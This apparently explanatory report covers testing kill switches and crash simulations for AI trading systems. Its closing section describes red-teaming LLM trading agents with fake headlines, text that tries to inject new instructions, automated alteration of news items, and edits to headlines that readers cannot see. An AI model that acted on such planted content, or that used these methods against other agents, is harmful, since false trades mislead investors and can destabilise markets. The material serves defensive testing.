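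In an exchange's test session, the firm's cancellations go to the exchange's own software. Some exchanges also provide testing symbols, dummy securities that members can trade without buying or selling anything real. An early version of *RTS 7* (2015), the European standard for exchanges, called for exchanges to describe these symbols in as much detail as real contracts, so that members could use them effectively.

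Such sessions can lack realistic trading by other firms. Moscow Exchange (2024) reported that its clients generated between 1.8% and 4.7% of the transactions in its load test of 26 October 2024, depending on the market. On the derivatives market, no members with servers in the exchange's own data centre took part. Such traffic can test the exchange's capacity very well, but a trading firm learns little from it about how its cancellations would compete with those of other firms in a panic.

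Only a small live position tests the real connections, the real permissions and the staff at their usual desks. The firm might allow the system to trade no more than 200 shares of one heavily traded stock, with a pre-trade control to enforce the limit. Orders that a firm enters only to cancel them can look like the deceptive orders for which prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao after the 2010 crash. It is safer to stop the system while it is sending small orders it would have sent anyway, and to tell the compliance department beforehand.

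A live drill can't replace the yearly stress test in RTS 6, because the firm has to run that test without affecting its live systems. A sensible plan would run most repetitions in the isolated copy, use exchange sessions after changes to a connection, and reserve the live drill for what the other two can't reproduce.

### Trigger the stop without warning

Testers should introduce a fault without warning and wait for someone to notice, because an operator who expects a drill will already be watching the screen. They might make the system repeat each order or cut off its price feed. This measures how long detection, decision and cancellation take together. Pressing the stop button directly is still worth testing separately, because it shows how long cancellation alone takes.

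A few people have to know about the drill: someone to lead it, someone else who can end it, and a compliance officer who can explain any odd orders. In a live drill, the broker may need a contact too. They should agree on a phrase that means a real problem has begun, because if a real crash starts during a drill, staff might otherwise wait for someone to call the drill off.

The drill should also test whether the operator can reach someone with authority. The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* lists a duty for firms to ensure that compliance staff have contact with people who can cancel all unexecuted orders. Testers can have someone call the phone number during lunch to check that it still works.

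Drills should sometimes take place at inconvenient times. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK, the team monitoring internal orders at Citigroup's London trading firm had staff on leave. At 8:48 a.m. it handed its duties to another desk, which normally looked after external clients' orders. Eight minutes later, a trader sent a badly wrong order.

### Manual and automatic triggers

A trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares but, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. This created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks. Because a price feed was missing, the screen multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of the index price of about $7,684, and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

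The order system then produced 711 warnings in one window that showed 18 lines at a time. Of these, 65 were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, according to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024). The others were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling through the list. Another window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

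The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, but each one checked only a single stock's order. Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the value of a whole basket. The equivalent desk in New York had been using one since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA found that such a block in London would have cancelled the entire basket.

The execution software rejected another seven orders and began selling the rest. Its automatic controls then suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion, leaving 42 orders worth $24.6 billion free to trade. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares. It didn't sell more partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day.

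In the first six seconds, the software raised 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the covering desk didn't pass them on. It was answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling other desks to find out what had caused it. A second team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders, and followed up four hours later after getting no reply.

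Selling began at 8:56:40. At about 9:07 the trader noticed a position in the wrong direction on a risk screen, and at 9:10:30 cancelled the orders "after several attempts", 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the selling began. Detection took about ten minutes, and finding the error and cancelling the orders took another three and a half. Sales averaged roughly $100 million a minute, so needing several attempts to cancel was expensive. Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of large European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes of the start.

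Automatic controls blocked or suspended well over 90% of the mistaken basket. A soft block, by contrast, is a warning that an operator can dismiss, so it depends on the operator's attention. A drill should therefore count it as an alert, not a stop. RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Risk managers must verify the decision, and a designated person must authorise it.

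Knight's losses are also a reason to make the trigger automatic. The firm had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the mistaken trades, but hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. Knight's unwanted positions, long and short together, reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes. At that average pace, they would have passed $2 million in about one second. The positions surely grew unevenly, and the account also held positions from other sources, but an automatic stop at the limit would probably have triggered very early.

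The main objection to automatic triggers is that they also fire when nothing is wrong. A trigger that checks the system once a second makes 23,400 checks in a US trading day of six and a half hours. If each check has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, the firm will have a false alarm about every four trading days. Operators who get used to false halts may restart the system without investigating, or ask for a higher threshold.

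One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices unusually volatile. That may well have been reasonable, but nobody reviewed it for over two years. On the day of the accident, the control suspended eight orders, and the FCA found that it would have suspended more at 5%. Testers should run normal trading data through every trigger to count the false halts, then run the fault through the same settings, and adjust any threshold that fails either test.

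A person can also catch trouble that no rule covers. Citigroup's trader noticed the error because the risk screen showed a negative position instead of a positive one. The PRA's demand for both automatic and manual triggers therefore makes sense. The automatic trigger should act on a few simple limits, such as total order value, losses, or shares sent beyond the customer's order. The operator should be able to stop the system at any time without asking permission, even if doing so occasionally turns out to be a mistake.

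A drill has to test the automatic trigger and the operators separately, because whichever responds first will hide a failure in the other. In one run, the testers disable the automatic trigger and see whether the operators notice the problem. In another, they tell the operators to do nothing and see whether the automatic trigger works. Both runs should take place in the isolated copy of the trading system.

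Tests should also follow one bad order through every system it would pass through. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never testing the flow of trades across several of them. A test of the London order screen alone could have confirmed that the soft warnings appeared, as they did on the day of the error. A better drill would enter a basket 1,000 times too large with the price feed missing, and measure how much of it reached a simulated exchange.

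### Measure, then reconcile

During the drill, the testers record when the fault began, when the first alert appeared, when a person or an automated control gave the stop command, and when the exchange confirmed the last cancellation. The intervals between these times show which stage to fix, since a total of 36 seconds could come from a slow operator or a slow system.

The firm's own screen isn't enough to prove that everything has stopped. Suppose it shows 400 live orders when the stop command is sent and none five seconds later. The exchange's records show 376 cancellations and 19 orders filled before the cancellation arrived. That accounts for 395 orders, so the testers look for the other five and find them still open. They are worth only $40,000, but the firm has failed the drill because it believed it had no live orders when it did. The firm also has to count the 19 filled orders, worth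 $152,000, in its residual exposure.

Tests also need to cover partly filled orders. When Citigroup's trader cancelled, 283 of the 284 orders in the execution software had already been partly filled. A system that records such orders only as cancelled will understate what the firm has sold.

RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and other partners, in real time if those partners supply data that way, and to be able to calculate their outstanding exposure in real time. It makes sense to run the drill with the ordinary reconciliation tools under heavy load, because they may fail when volume rises. Knight's main risk monitor fell behind on busy days and produced inaccurate reports, and it didn't display the limits that staff were supposed to enforce. One part of Knight's system had registered that the customers' orders were complete, but the router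 never received that information.

Another safeguard can slow the stop. RTS 6 requires firms to limit the number of messages they send to an exchange, and cancellations count as messages. If the limit is 100 messages a second and the system has 3,000 live orders, cancelling them one by one will take 30 seconds. A drill with only ten live orders would not show this delay. The firm may need an exemption for emergency cancellations, or an exchange command that cancels many orders at once.

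Once no orders remain open, the testers value what the firm still holds and compare it with the pass mark. The firm decides separately whether to sell those holdings, because selling during a crash can make it worse. The kill switch should do only what the firm has decided in advance.

### Restart under control

In an October 2024 test, Moscow Exchange found that stopping can take seconds and restarting much longer. The exchange was testing a prototype hot backup for its derivatives market, a second copy of the trading engine that runs alongside the main one and takes over if the main one fails. When testers simulated the failure of the part that passes messages, the backup took over within four seconds. It took two seconds when they simulated the failure of the server that checks risk and collateral before a trade.

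The testers then simulated the failure of the server that matches buyers with sellers. The main and backup copies reported a data mismatch, and the exchange's kill switch automatically halted the trading engine at 13:41:11. This stopped the engine for a whole market, not just one firm's orders. Staff synchronised the data files by hand and completed the restart by 14:20:18, about 39 minutes later.

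Halting was probably right, because an exchange that kept running with two conflicting records might not have known who had bought what. Moscow Exchange concluded that the prototype needed more work and began investigating the cause. It also reported that takeover times of two to four seconds met its expectations, but that range excludes the failure that stopped the market. A firm could mislead itself in the same way by averaging only the drills in which the system recovered.

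A 39-minute outage lasts a tenth of the US trading day. During that time, a trading firm holds positions that its usual system can't adjust, so it should measure the time to restart as well as the time to halt, and know how else it would manage those positions. It shouldn't aim for the fastest possible restart, because an operator under pressure to resume may restart the system with the fault still in it.

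The PRA expects a person, not a program, to restart trading after a kill switch has stopped it. The written procedure should state who may do this and what they need to consider. Before restarting, that person should have evidence that no order is live, that the firm's positions match the exchange's records, and that someone has found the cause or isolated the part that failed. The system can then resume with much lower limits, perhaps one order a second in a single stock, while staff monitor it.

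An LLM trading agent needs a further check because its memory may be out of date. It may still contain a plan from before the stop to sell another 5,000 shares, or a record of orders that the kill switch has since cancelled. Staff should delete pending instructions, give the agent a current list of its positions, and confirm that the supplier has not changed the model version. Ideally, they should also review the agent's first few decisions before any reach the market.

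Finally, the testers have to remove everything they added. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster-recovery test over a weekend using test data. One desk mistakenly kept using the data when trading opened on Monday, and the desk's automated price quotes cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. In response, Knight added a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. Any drill needs the same check, and the testers also need to confirm that they have restored the normal limits and re-enabled every trigger they switched off.

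## How to build a simulated crash

A drill does not show how the market would respond to the stop. To find out, testers need an artificial market in which the AI trading system's selling moves the price and other traders react.

### Why recorded prices are not enough

The easiest way to simulate a crash is to replay a real one. Testers feed the system the prices from a day when the market crashed, record the orders it tries to send, and calculate its profit or loss at those prices. A replay is useful for checking that alerts go off and that the software handles fast data. It also tests every version of the system under the same conditions.

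The recorded market doesn't react to the system's orders. Suppose the recording shows 10,000 shares trading at $40 over the next minute, and the system places an order to sell 200,000. A simple replay credits it with $8 million, as if it could sell 20 times the recorded volume without moving the price. A stricter replay might let it sell only a tenth of the recorded volume, or 1,000 shares. That removes the imaginary proceeds, but the price a minute later is still the recorded price, unaffected by the sale.

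Replaying recorded prices is a seriously flawed way to test an override. The prices are the same whether the operator stops the system at 2:41 p.m. or 2:50, so the test can't show whether the stop slowed the crash or made it worse. A replay also can't show herding. Forty copies of an agent run through the same recording would each sell to the same buyers, although in a real market those buyers could take only a fraction of the shares.

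### How a reactive simulation works

In a reactive simulation, each order changes the market that the next trader sees. The designers first decide how orders set the price. An order book is the more realistic choice. Suppose buyers want 300 shares at $40.00, 500 at $39.90 and 1,200 at $39.50. An agent that immediately sells 1,000 shares fills the first two orders and 200 shares of the third. It receives an average of $39.85 a share, and the highest bid left for the next seller is $39.50.

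The alternative is a price-impact rule, a formula that moves the price according to the balance of buying and selling. For example, the rule might lower the price by 1% for every 10,000 shares of net selling. It runs quickly and needs little data, and it is adequate for a first look at herding. But a test of the stop needs an order book, because without one there are no waiting orders for the kill functionality to cancel and testers can't measure the time to halt.

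The market also needs other traders. Market makers offer to buy and sell all day, but withdraw when they hold too much or have lost too much. Value investors buy once the price falls far enough below what they think the shares are worth, and momentum traders sell because the price is falling. The value investors need particularly careful design, because if they have unlimited money and buy at 3% below the starting price, the simulation can't produce a fall of much more than 3%, whatever the AI does.

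Testers then connect the AI trading system with the same prompt, tools, model version and pre-trade controls that it uses in live trading. The simulated clock has to keep running while the model works. If an agent's chain of analysts and managers takes 90 seconds to decide and the market pauses during that time, a slow agent will look like a fast one. The simulator should record the delay and deliver the order 90 simulated seconds later, at the market price at that point. Controls should also take as long as they do in practice, so a kill switch that took six seconds in the firm's drill should take six seconds in the simulation.

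The testers first let the market run undisturbed to show that it is stable, then introduce the shock. They record how far the price falls and how long it takes to recover, along with the firm's time to halt and residual exposure.

### Run the same crash with and without the stop

One run proves very little because simulated traders act partly at random. Two runs draw the same random numbers if they use the same seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Testers can therefore run a crash with the kill switch on and again with it off, giving the background traders the same random numbers both times.

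The gain can be large. If A is the price fall with the control and B the fall without it, then

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

Suppose the falls in each set of runs have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With unrelated seeds, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 18. If shared seeds give the two falls a correlation of 0.9, the variance of the difference drops to 1.8. To estimate the control's average effect with a standard error of 0.3 points, the testers would need 200 pairs of runs with unrelated seeds or 20 with shared seeds.

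Two runs that share a seed can stop being comparable partway through. If all traders draw from one stream of random numbers and the kill switch removes a trader in one run, every trader after it in the queue gets a different number than in the other run. Giving each trader its own stream prevents this.

Language models are harder to control. *Ex Machina*, a working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues published by the European Central Bank (ECB) in May 2026, reports that 30 copies of one model reached different decisions even though they received identical instructions and had their randomness setting at zero. The researchers attribute this to tiny numerical differences between calls. Testers who use LLM trading agents should therefore run each seed several times and report the range of results as well as the average.

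As in a drill, one control can keep another from being tested. If a firm's kill switch stops the selling early, for example, the price may never reach the LULD band. Testers can try each control alone, then remove one at a time from the full set. Testing all 32 combinations of five controls 100 times each would take 3,200 runs, which is easy with simple traders but expensive with language models.

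### Markets built from rules

Rule-based agent models are the oldest of the three main kinds of simulator. A programmer writes the behaviour of each type of trader, and the traders' orders set the prices. ABIDES, released in 2020, is a well-known example. A related model, ABIDES-Economist (2024), simulates a whole economy with agents that learn. Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues note in *TradeFM* (2026) that designers used to write the agents' behaviour by hand but have recently had some success fitting it to real market data.

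A crash is easy to explain when the simulated traders follow explicit rules. If market makers withdraw at a loss of $50,000, testers can change that limit to $100,000 and see whether the crash still happens. To check that a simulation is realistic, testers usually compare its prices with stylised facts, which are statistical patterns found in almost every real market. Extreme price moves are more common than a bell curve predicts, turbulent periods cluster together, and one price move is almost no help in predicting the direction of the next.

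Several different sets of rules can pass that check by producing the same patterns, but they may give different results when a tenth of the traders disappear.

### Markets learned from real orders

A generative simulator learns from recorded orders instead of written rules. TradeFM, from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, is a model with 524 million parameters, trained on 10.7 billion tokens of US stock-market data from 2024. It works much like a language model, but predicts the next order or cancellation instead of the next word. Each prediction combines a time gap, a price, a size, a side (buy or sell) and an action (add or cancel), which gives 16,384 possible events. A simulated exchange processes the event, updates the order book and returns the new state of the market to the model. The simulation starts from 1,024 recorded events, but it is reactive because each new prediction takes the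 updated market into account.

Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues tested the exchange and the model separately. To test the exchange, they replayed real orders through it and compared the simulated trades with the real ones. The correlation was 0.91 for trade size and 0.98 for the number of trades needed to complete an order. To test the model, they let it generate its own orders for nine stocks and compared the results with nine months of data it had not trained on.

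One measure was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1. For price changes over ten seconds, TradeFM's average distance from the real data was 0.013. A Hawkes model, in which each order makes further orders more likely, scored 0.039, and traders acting at random scored 0.376. Over two minutes, TradeFM's distance grew to 0.043. TradeFM did slightly worse than the Hawkes model on the gap between the best buying and selling prices. This matters in a crash because that gap tends to widen.

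The researchers also tried a simple stress test. For one stock, they injected sell orders at ten times the frequency in the real data and averaged the price over ten runs. The price fell, and it rose when they injected buy orders instead. The model therefore moves the price in the right direction. A tester also needs to know whether the price falls by the right amount, which the experiment couldn't establish because it had no real crash for comparison. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues describe their stress-testing work as preliminary.

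Two details of the model's design call for caution in a crash test. A run of 1,024 events covers only two to five minutes of trading in a busy stock, which is too short for a flash crash and its recovery. The model also groups the most extreme 1% of values at each end of the price data into catch-all categories, so it may not distinguish a stock that has fallen 15% since the market opened from one that has fallen 40%. This would rarely matter on an ordinary day, but a crash happens entirely in that extreme range.

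TradeFM doesn't take news as input either, so testers can't give it a false headline. They could instead use it to simulate the background market, while LLM trading agents read the headline and send orders to the same exchange. An earlier generative simulator, MarS (2025), was trained on about 500 Chinese stocks and needs the full order book, whereas TradeFM needs only the stream of orders.

### Markets populated by language models

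In the third kind of simulator, language models make the traders' decisions. Anand and colleagues cite two examples. Lopez-Lira (2025) released open-source software in which LLM agents trade against value investors, momentum traders and market makers, and Gao and colleagues (2024) found that a varied group of LLM investors produced price movements like those in real markets. Wang and Saxena's simulated market, where a fake headline crashed the price, is also of this kind.

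These simulators let testers run the same model and prompt that the firm uses, so they can observe how its trading agent reacts to a rumour in the simulated market. In a rule-based market, a programmer has to guess how an LLM agent would react.

The drawback of using language models as traders is cost. If 400 agents each decide once a minute for an hour, one run takes 24,000 model calls. A hundred runs with a control and a hundred without it would take 4.8 million calls, or $24,000 at half a cent each. This is a reason to use language models only for the traders that need them. *Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, 2026) describes a simulator that can run LLM agents, but uses scripted ones for its main evaluation of 1,200 scenarios. Scripted agents are fast and repeatable, but they panic only under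 conditions written into the script.

LLM agents could produce realistic price patterns for different reasons from human traders, so these patterns are weaker evidence here than they seem. The models' training data also probably includes accounts of famous crashes. An agent that recognises 6 May 2010 may buy because its training data described the recovery in prices that afternoon. Testers should change the names, dates and price levels, and check whether the results change.

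### Choose the scenarios

To find scenarios, a firm can list everything its system depends on, such as news, prices, a model supplier and willing buyers, and ask what would happen if each were wrong, late or missing. It should then ask how many other traders depend on the same thing, since a fault that affects one firm rarely causes a crash. The table applies this method to five scenarios.

| Scenario | What the testers change | What sets the severity | Control under most pressure |
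|---|---|---|---|
| False news | Every agent that reads news receives a fake headline, and later a correction | Share of agents that read it; minutes until the correction | The firm's own loss and position limits |
| Large sell program | A new seller takes a fixed share of trading volume | Size of the order compared with the buy orders in the book | LULD and the market-wide circuit breaker |
| Loss of a data feed | Prices freeze for some agents while trading goes on | Length of the outage; share of agents affected | Automatic stop for out-of-date prices |
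| Failure of a shared model | One supplier's model stops answering, or gives all its users the same bad answer | Share of trading that relies on the model | Stops that work without the supplier |
| Liquidity withdrawn | Market makers cancel most of their buy orders | Share of buy orders removed; speed of removal | Pre-trade limits on price and size |

The failure of a shared model needs two separate tests. If the model stops responding, its users stop both buying and selling, and the main danger is a market with too few orders. If it gives everyone the same bad answer, they may all sell at once. A stop that works well in the second case could make the first worse by removing even more traders.

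A simulation that uses false news also needs a version in which the news is true. Selling is a sensible response to a real bankruptcy, and a control that halts every seller may only delay a justified fall in price.

Real crises often combine several problems, so testers can run the five scenarios in pairs. Of the ten possible pairs, the most useful are those in which one problem could cause the other. For example, a large sell program could create so much traffic that price feeds fall behind. Before each run, testers should write down which control should act and how soon, just as they set pass marks before a drill.

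### Set the severity from a past crash

You et al. subjected a simulated stablecoin, a crypto token meant to hold a fixed price, to a 10% fall in the value of its backing assets and a 50% collapse in sentiment. The 10% fall has a clear meaning outside the simulation, but the sentiment figure cannot be compared with a real event because its meaning depends entirely on how the designers define sentiment. Still, the paper makes a strong case for including bad periods. It argues that earlier stablecoin designs based their reserves on data from calm markets and left out crashes such as that of March 2020, when one stablecoin moved 15% away from its target price.

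A shock is easier to interpret when it is based on a past event. The testers should separate the causes of the event from its results and put only the causes into the simulation. In the crash of 6 May 2010, the causes include the $4.1 billion sell order, the program's 9% rule and the $6 billion of buy orders at the start of the day. The results include the speed of the fall and the drop in buy orders to about 1% of their starting value.

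Testers can use ratios to size the sell order, since dollar amounts don't transfer well between markets. In the 2010 E-Mini crash, the sell order equalled about 68% of the buy orders at the start of the day. For a simulated stock that normally has $20 million of buy orders, the equivalent is a sell order of about $13.7 million, at the same 9% of volume. The testers then check whether the price falls by about 3% in four minutes, as the E-Mini did. If the price barely moves, the simulated buyers are probably too patient or have too much money.

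If the testers instead delete 99% of the buy orders by hand, they have assumed the price collapse rather than simulated its cause. Deleting orders is legitimate in the withdrawn liquidity scenario, which tests how the AI trading system copes with a thin market. Matching the 2010 level would leave about $193,000 of buy orders in the book.

With enough adjustable settings, almost any simulator can reproduce one crash, so testers should check it against a second. Citigroup's accident of 2 May 2022 is a good candidate because regulators documented the sales minute by minute. Testers could set the market depth to match European shares on a UK public holiday, keep the traders' rules the same, and see whether $1.4 billion of sales produces a fall close to the actual 4%. A bad miss would be a good reason not to trust the simulator, though a close match wouldn't prove that it can simulate the next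 crash accurately.

The past event is a starting point, since the next crash could be larger. Testers can run the shock at its historical size, then at 1.5, 2 and 3 times that size, until the stop no longer meets its pass marks. The firm learns more from finding the size at which the stop fails than from a single pass.

### A run on a simulated fund

The most detailed official evidence on how the type of AI affects a crisis comes from a much simpler simulation, with no order book. Anand and colleagues studied a run on a mutual fund, in which investors rush to redeem (sell their shares back to the fund) because they fear that others will. The researchers summarize the study in the ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). Only one of the four researchers works at the ECB, and the paper gives their views, not the bank's.

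The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can redeem. An investor who redeems gets 1 immediately. The fund has to sell 1.25 of assets to pay out that 1, because it sells in a hurry, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays gets

(50 − 1.25 × W) ÷ (50 − W) × 2 × θ

where θ (theta) is the strength of the economy. With θ at 0.6 and no redemptions, staying pays 1.2. If 29 others redeem, it pays only 0.79, and the last investor would do better to join them. The break-even point is 20 redemptions.

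In theory, each investor should redeem when θ is below 0.5 and stay when it is above about 0.77, whatever the others do. Between those values, either outcome can sustain itself. The researchers tested two types of AI investor at 25 values of θ from 0.4 to 1.

The first type used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and reward. Each investor estimated the value of redeeming and of staying, and after each attempt moved the estimate a tenth of the way towards the actual payoff. The investors trained over 500,000 episodes, trying random actions less and less often, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The second type was DeepSeek's R1 language model, which received a written description of the game and made one decision. The researchers ran it three times and used another language model to classify its reasoning.

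Both types of investor behaved as the theory predicts at the extremes of θ. In the middle range, the Q-learning investors all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher, but the language models' choices varied. At θ = 0.55, some predicted that the others would stay and stayed themselves, while the rest redeemed, either because they predicted a run or to avoid the worst case.

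The researchers then made staying risky. The fund paid its full return with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff was unchanged. The language models hardly changed their behaviour, but the Q-learning investors now redeemed whenever θ was below about 0.85, even though staying was already the better choice at much lower values, whatever the others did.

The cause is what psychologists call the hot stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself on a hot stove and then avoids cold ones too. Suppose an investor estimates that staying is worth 1.7. One default lowers the estimate to 1.53, and six in a row lower it to about 0.90, below the certain payoff of 1 for redeeming. The investor then redeems except when it experiments at random. These experiments become rarer over time, so it seldom finds out that staying is usually better. When the researchers let investors recover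 0.75 after a default instead of nothing, while keeping the average return the same, the switching point fell by about 0.2.

More information had opposite effects on the language models and the Q-learning investors. When each language model received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, all 30 reasoned the same way, redeeming if their reading was below some threshold. They still split 16 to 14 at θ = 0.55, but this was because their readings differed. Inaccurate readings made the Q-learning investors redeem more often than the theory predicts.

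Wording also mattered, as the language models redeemed less when the researchers described the same payoffs without mentioning a fund or money. Anand and colleagues suspect that financial language makes the models more cautious, though they didn't test that explanation. A firm that paraphrases its agent's prompt for a simulation could therefore change the behavior it is trying to test.

The experiment doesn't rule out herding by LLM trading agents, since it used one language model and a single decision and gave the investors no news to read. All three models that Wang and Saxena tested sold everything in response to one fake headline. The two findings are compatible if language models make the same choice when a signal is strong and different choices when it is ambiguous. The clarity of a headline would then be an important setting in any scenario. The ECB paper recommends circuit breakers,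 but its simulation didn't include one, so it offers no evidence on whether they work. The simulation also kept the two types of investor separate, whereas a real market would mix them.

### The central banks' work on herding

Central banks have begun to ask which features of an agent's design cause herding. In her April 2026 letter to Parliament, Sarah Breeden wrote that the Bank of England was working on simulation methods with international counterparts, and she mentioned the work again in a May speech, *Modernising money and markets* (Breeden, 2026). At the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, she named the partners as Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. Breeden says in *Agents of change* that the Bank already has experience of stress simulations that run for several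 rounds, in which financial firms learn what the others have done and respond.

The project had apparently published no results by late November 2026. That month, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee considered what might happen if many AI agents responded to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). One of its members, Jonathan Hall, warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Neither report attributes these concerns to findings from the joint simulations.

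A simulation could isolate the causes of herding by changing one feature at a time. In an invented example, 40 agents read an ambiguous headline. If they share a model and a prompt, 36 sell. If they use four different models with the same prompt, 34 sell, and if they share a model but have different prompts, 22 sell. Here the shared prompt matters much more than the shared model, so forcing firms to use different model suppliers would do little to reduce herding. The headline has to be ambiguous because even independent traders would mostly sell after plainly bad news.

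The project may also look at remedies. Breeden suggested in her letter that it could explore how an agent's objective should take account of public policy. For instance, an agent might lose points for selling into a market with few buyers. If only one firm adopted this penalty, it would give an advantage to rivals who sold first. If every firm adopted it, the agents might all rush to sell just before it applied. A simulation could reveal this kind of side effect.

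Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the authorities are also considering whether markets need new guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch might stop every trader or only the AI trading systems. Some of the AI systems stopped by the narrower switch would have been buying, so testers could run both versions on the same seeds and see which leaves more buyers in the market.

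## Adversarial tests of the trading system and its controls

A simulated crash tests a system against trouble its designers have thought of. In red-teaming, people play the adversary and search for conditions in which the system trades harmfully or the stop fails. This search helps most with failures that occur only when two things go wrong at once. Suppose a stop fails only when the price feed is frozen and the firm is using its backup gateway. If each happens independently in 1% of simulated runs, both happen in one run in 10,000, so a thousand runs have less than a 10% chance of including the failure. A red team that has studied the system diagram can set up both faults in an afternoon.

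A red team's success rate doesn't measure the probability of a real failure, because the team chose the test conditions. No authority appears to have published a red-team procedure for AI trading systems, but a firm could build one from academic attacks on trading agents and the cyber tests that banks already undergo.

### Name the adversary and set limits

The testers first write down who the adversaries are, what they want and what they can access. University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes people who spread false financial news to profit from short-term trades, to attract clicks, for ideological reasons or to annoy investors. The people behind a fake report about Farmland Partners had already taken short positions, which gain when a share price falls.

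Which tests make sense depends on what an adversary can reach. In their review of trading-agent designs, Wang and Saxena distinguish attacks on information sources, attacks on the agent itself, and cases where a compromised agent's trades mislead other traders.

| Adversary | Within reach | What the testers make false |
|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | News sites and social media | Headlines and posts |
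| Intruder at a data supplier | Price, news and account feeds | Prices; the list of holdings |
| Insider, or intruder at the firm | The agent's instructions and memory | Instructions; records of past trades |
| Hostile trader | The market | The impression that orders and trades give |

Simulated markets can include hostile traders. In You and colleagues' stablecoin simulator, some agents spread rumours or time their withdrawals to push the coin off its target price.

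The red team and the firm then agree on which systems the team may access, for how long, and what would end the test early. False material has to stay inside the test environment. Publishing a fake headline to see how the live system reacts could mislead real investors, and regulators might well treat it as market manipulation.

The test also needs its own emergency stop, because it can't rely on the one the red team is trying to break. One person outside the team should be able to disconnect the whole test network, and should try doing so before the first attack.

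### Attack the news

Separately from their review, Wang and Saxena tested a simple trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026). Over roughly 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, they compared how the agent acted when given ordinary information and when one false item was added. They counted an attack as successful if the agent changed its action or the number of shares.

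False information changed 62% of the agent's decisions, while text that tried to give it new instructions changed 14%. The decision never changed in 150 reruns of the ordinary case with nothing false added, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Many AI security tests check only for new instructions, and a red team that did the same would have missed most of the problem.

Two false reports changed the agent's decision on all 15 stocks in every repetition. One claimed that the chief executive had been arrested, and the other that the finance chief had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. When the researchers removed signs of credibility, such as a named source, from the same claim, the success rate fell from 100% to 0%. The agent reacted to how credible the report looked and did not check whether it was true.

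The effect of an attack also depended on the agent's situation. A panel of false technical indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent was about to do nothing, but 12% when it was about to buy. A fake report of strong earnings changed 71% of decisions and a fake report of weak earnings 22%, probably because most of the agents held no shares and could do little in response to bad news. A red team studying crashes should therefore start the system with a large holding, then repeat each attack from other positions.

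A larger model, GPT-4o, resisted the false indicators completely, but false facts still changed 93% of its decisions. GPT-5 did no better. These models are old by late 2026, but the three newer models in the researchers' other study also sold everything in response to a fake headline.

Real news seems to have much less effect. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), agents that saw headlines sold 31.4% of their holdings in companies with bad news, while agents that didn't see them sold 31.2%, apparently because of the prices. Across matched runs, the headlines raised the selling rate by 1.3 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −1.7 to +4.5. Giving the agents another company's headlines didn't change their risk either.

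The two studies used different agents, so the comparison is rough. Most real bad news is much vaguer than an arrest, so a red team that uses only alarming headlines will overstate how easily news changes the system's decisions on an ordinary day. It should also test small errors in dull articles.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automated this kind of attack. The program altered details in real news, such as a figure or a stated cause, and discarded versions that differed too much from the original or that a detector flagged as false. It then favoured the kinds of alteration that had changed decisions before. In tests on Bitcoin data, altered items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, and 26.67% of its decisions changed. The attack could also bias the agent's instructions, for instance towards overconfidence, so the altered news may not explain the whole effect.

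A person who reads the same headlines as the model may not notice that they have been altered. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) changed headlines in ways that human readers can't see. Wang and Saxena report that the three researchers tested nine language models in a system that combined the models' analysis of the news with a price forecast, and that one day of altered headlines cut the system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Testers should log the exact text the model received, because an altered headline may look normal on an employee's screen.

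### Attack one member of a team

When an LLM trading agent has several roles, a false signal may fade or spread as it passes between them. Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, fed hostile social-media posts about Apple to several such designs, using data from November 2021. They varied the hostile share of the posts the system read from 15% to 75% and averaged five runs at each level.

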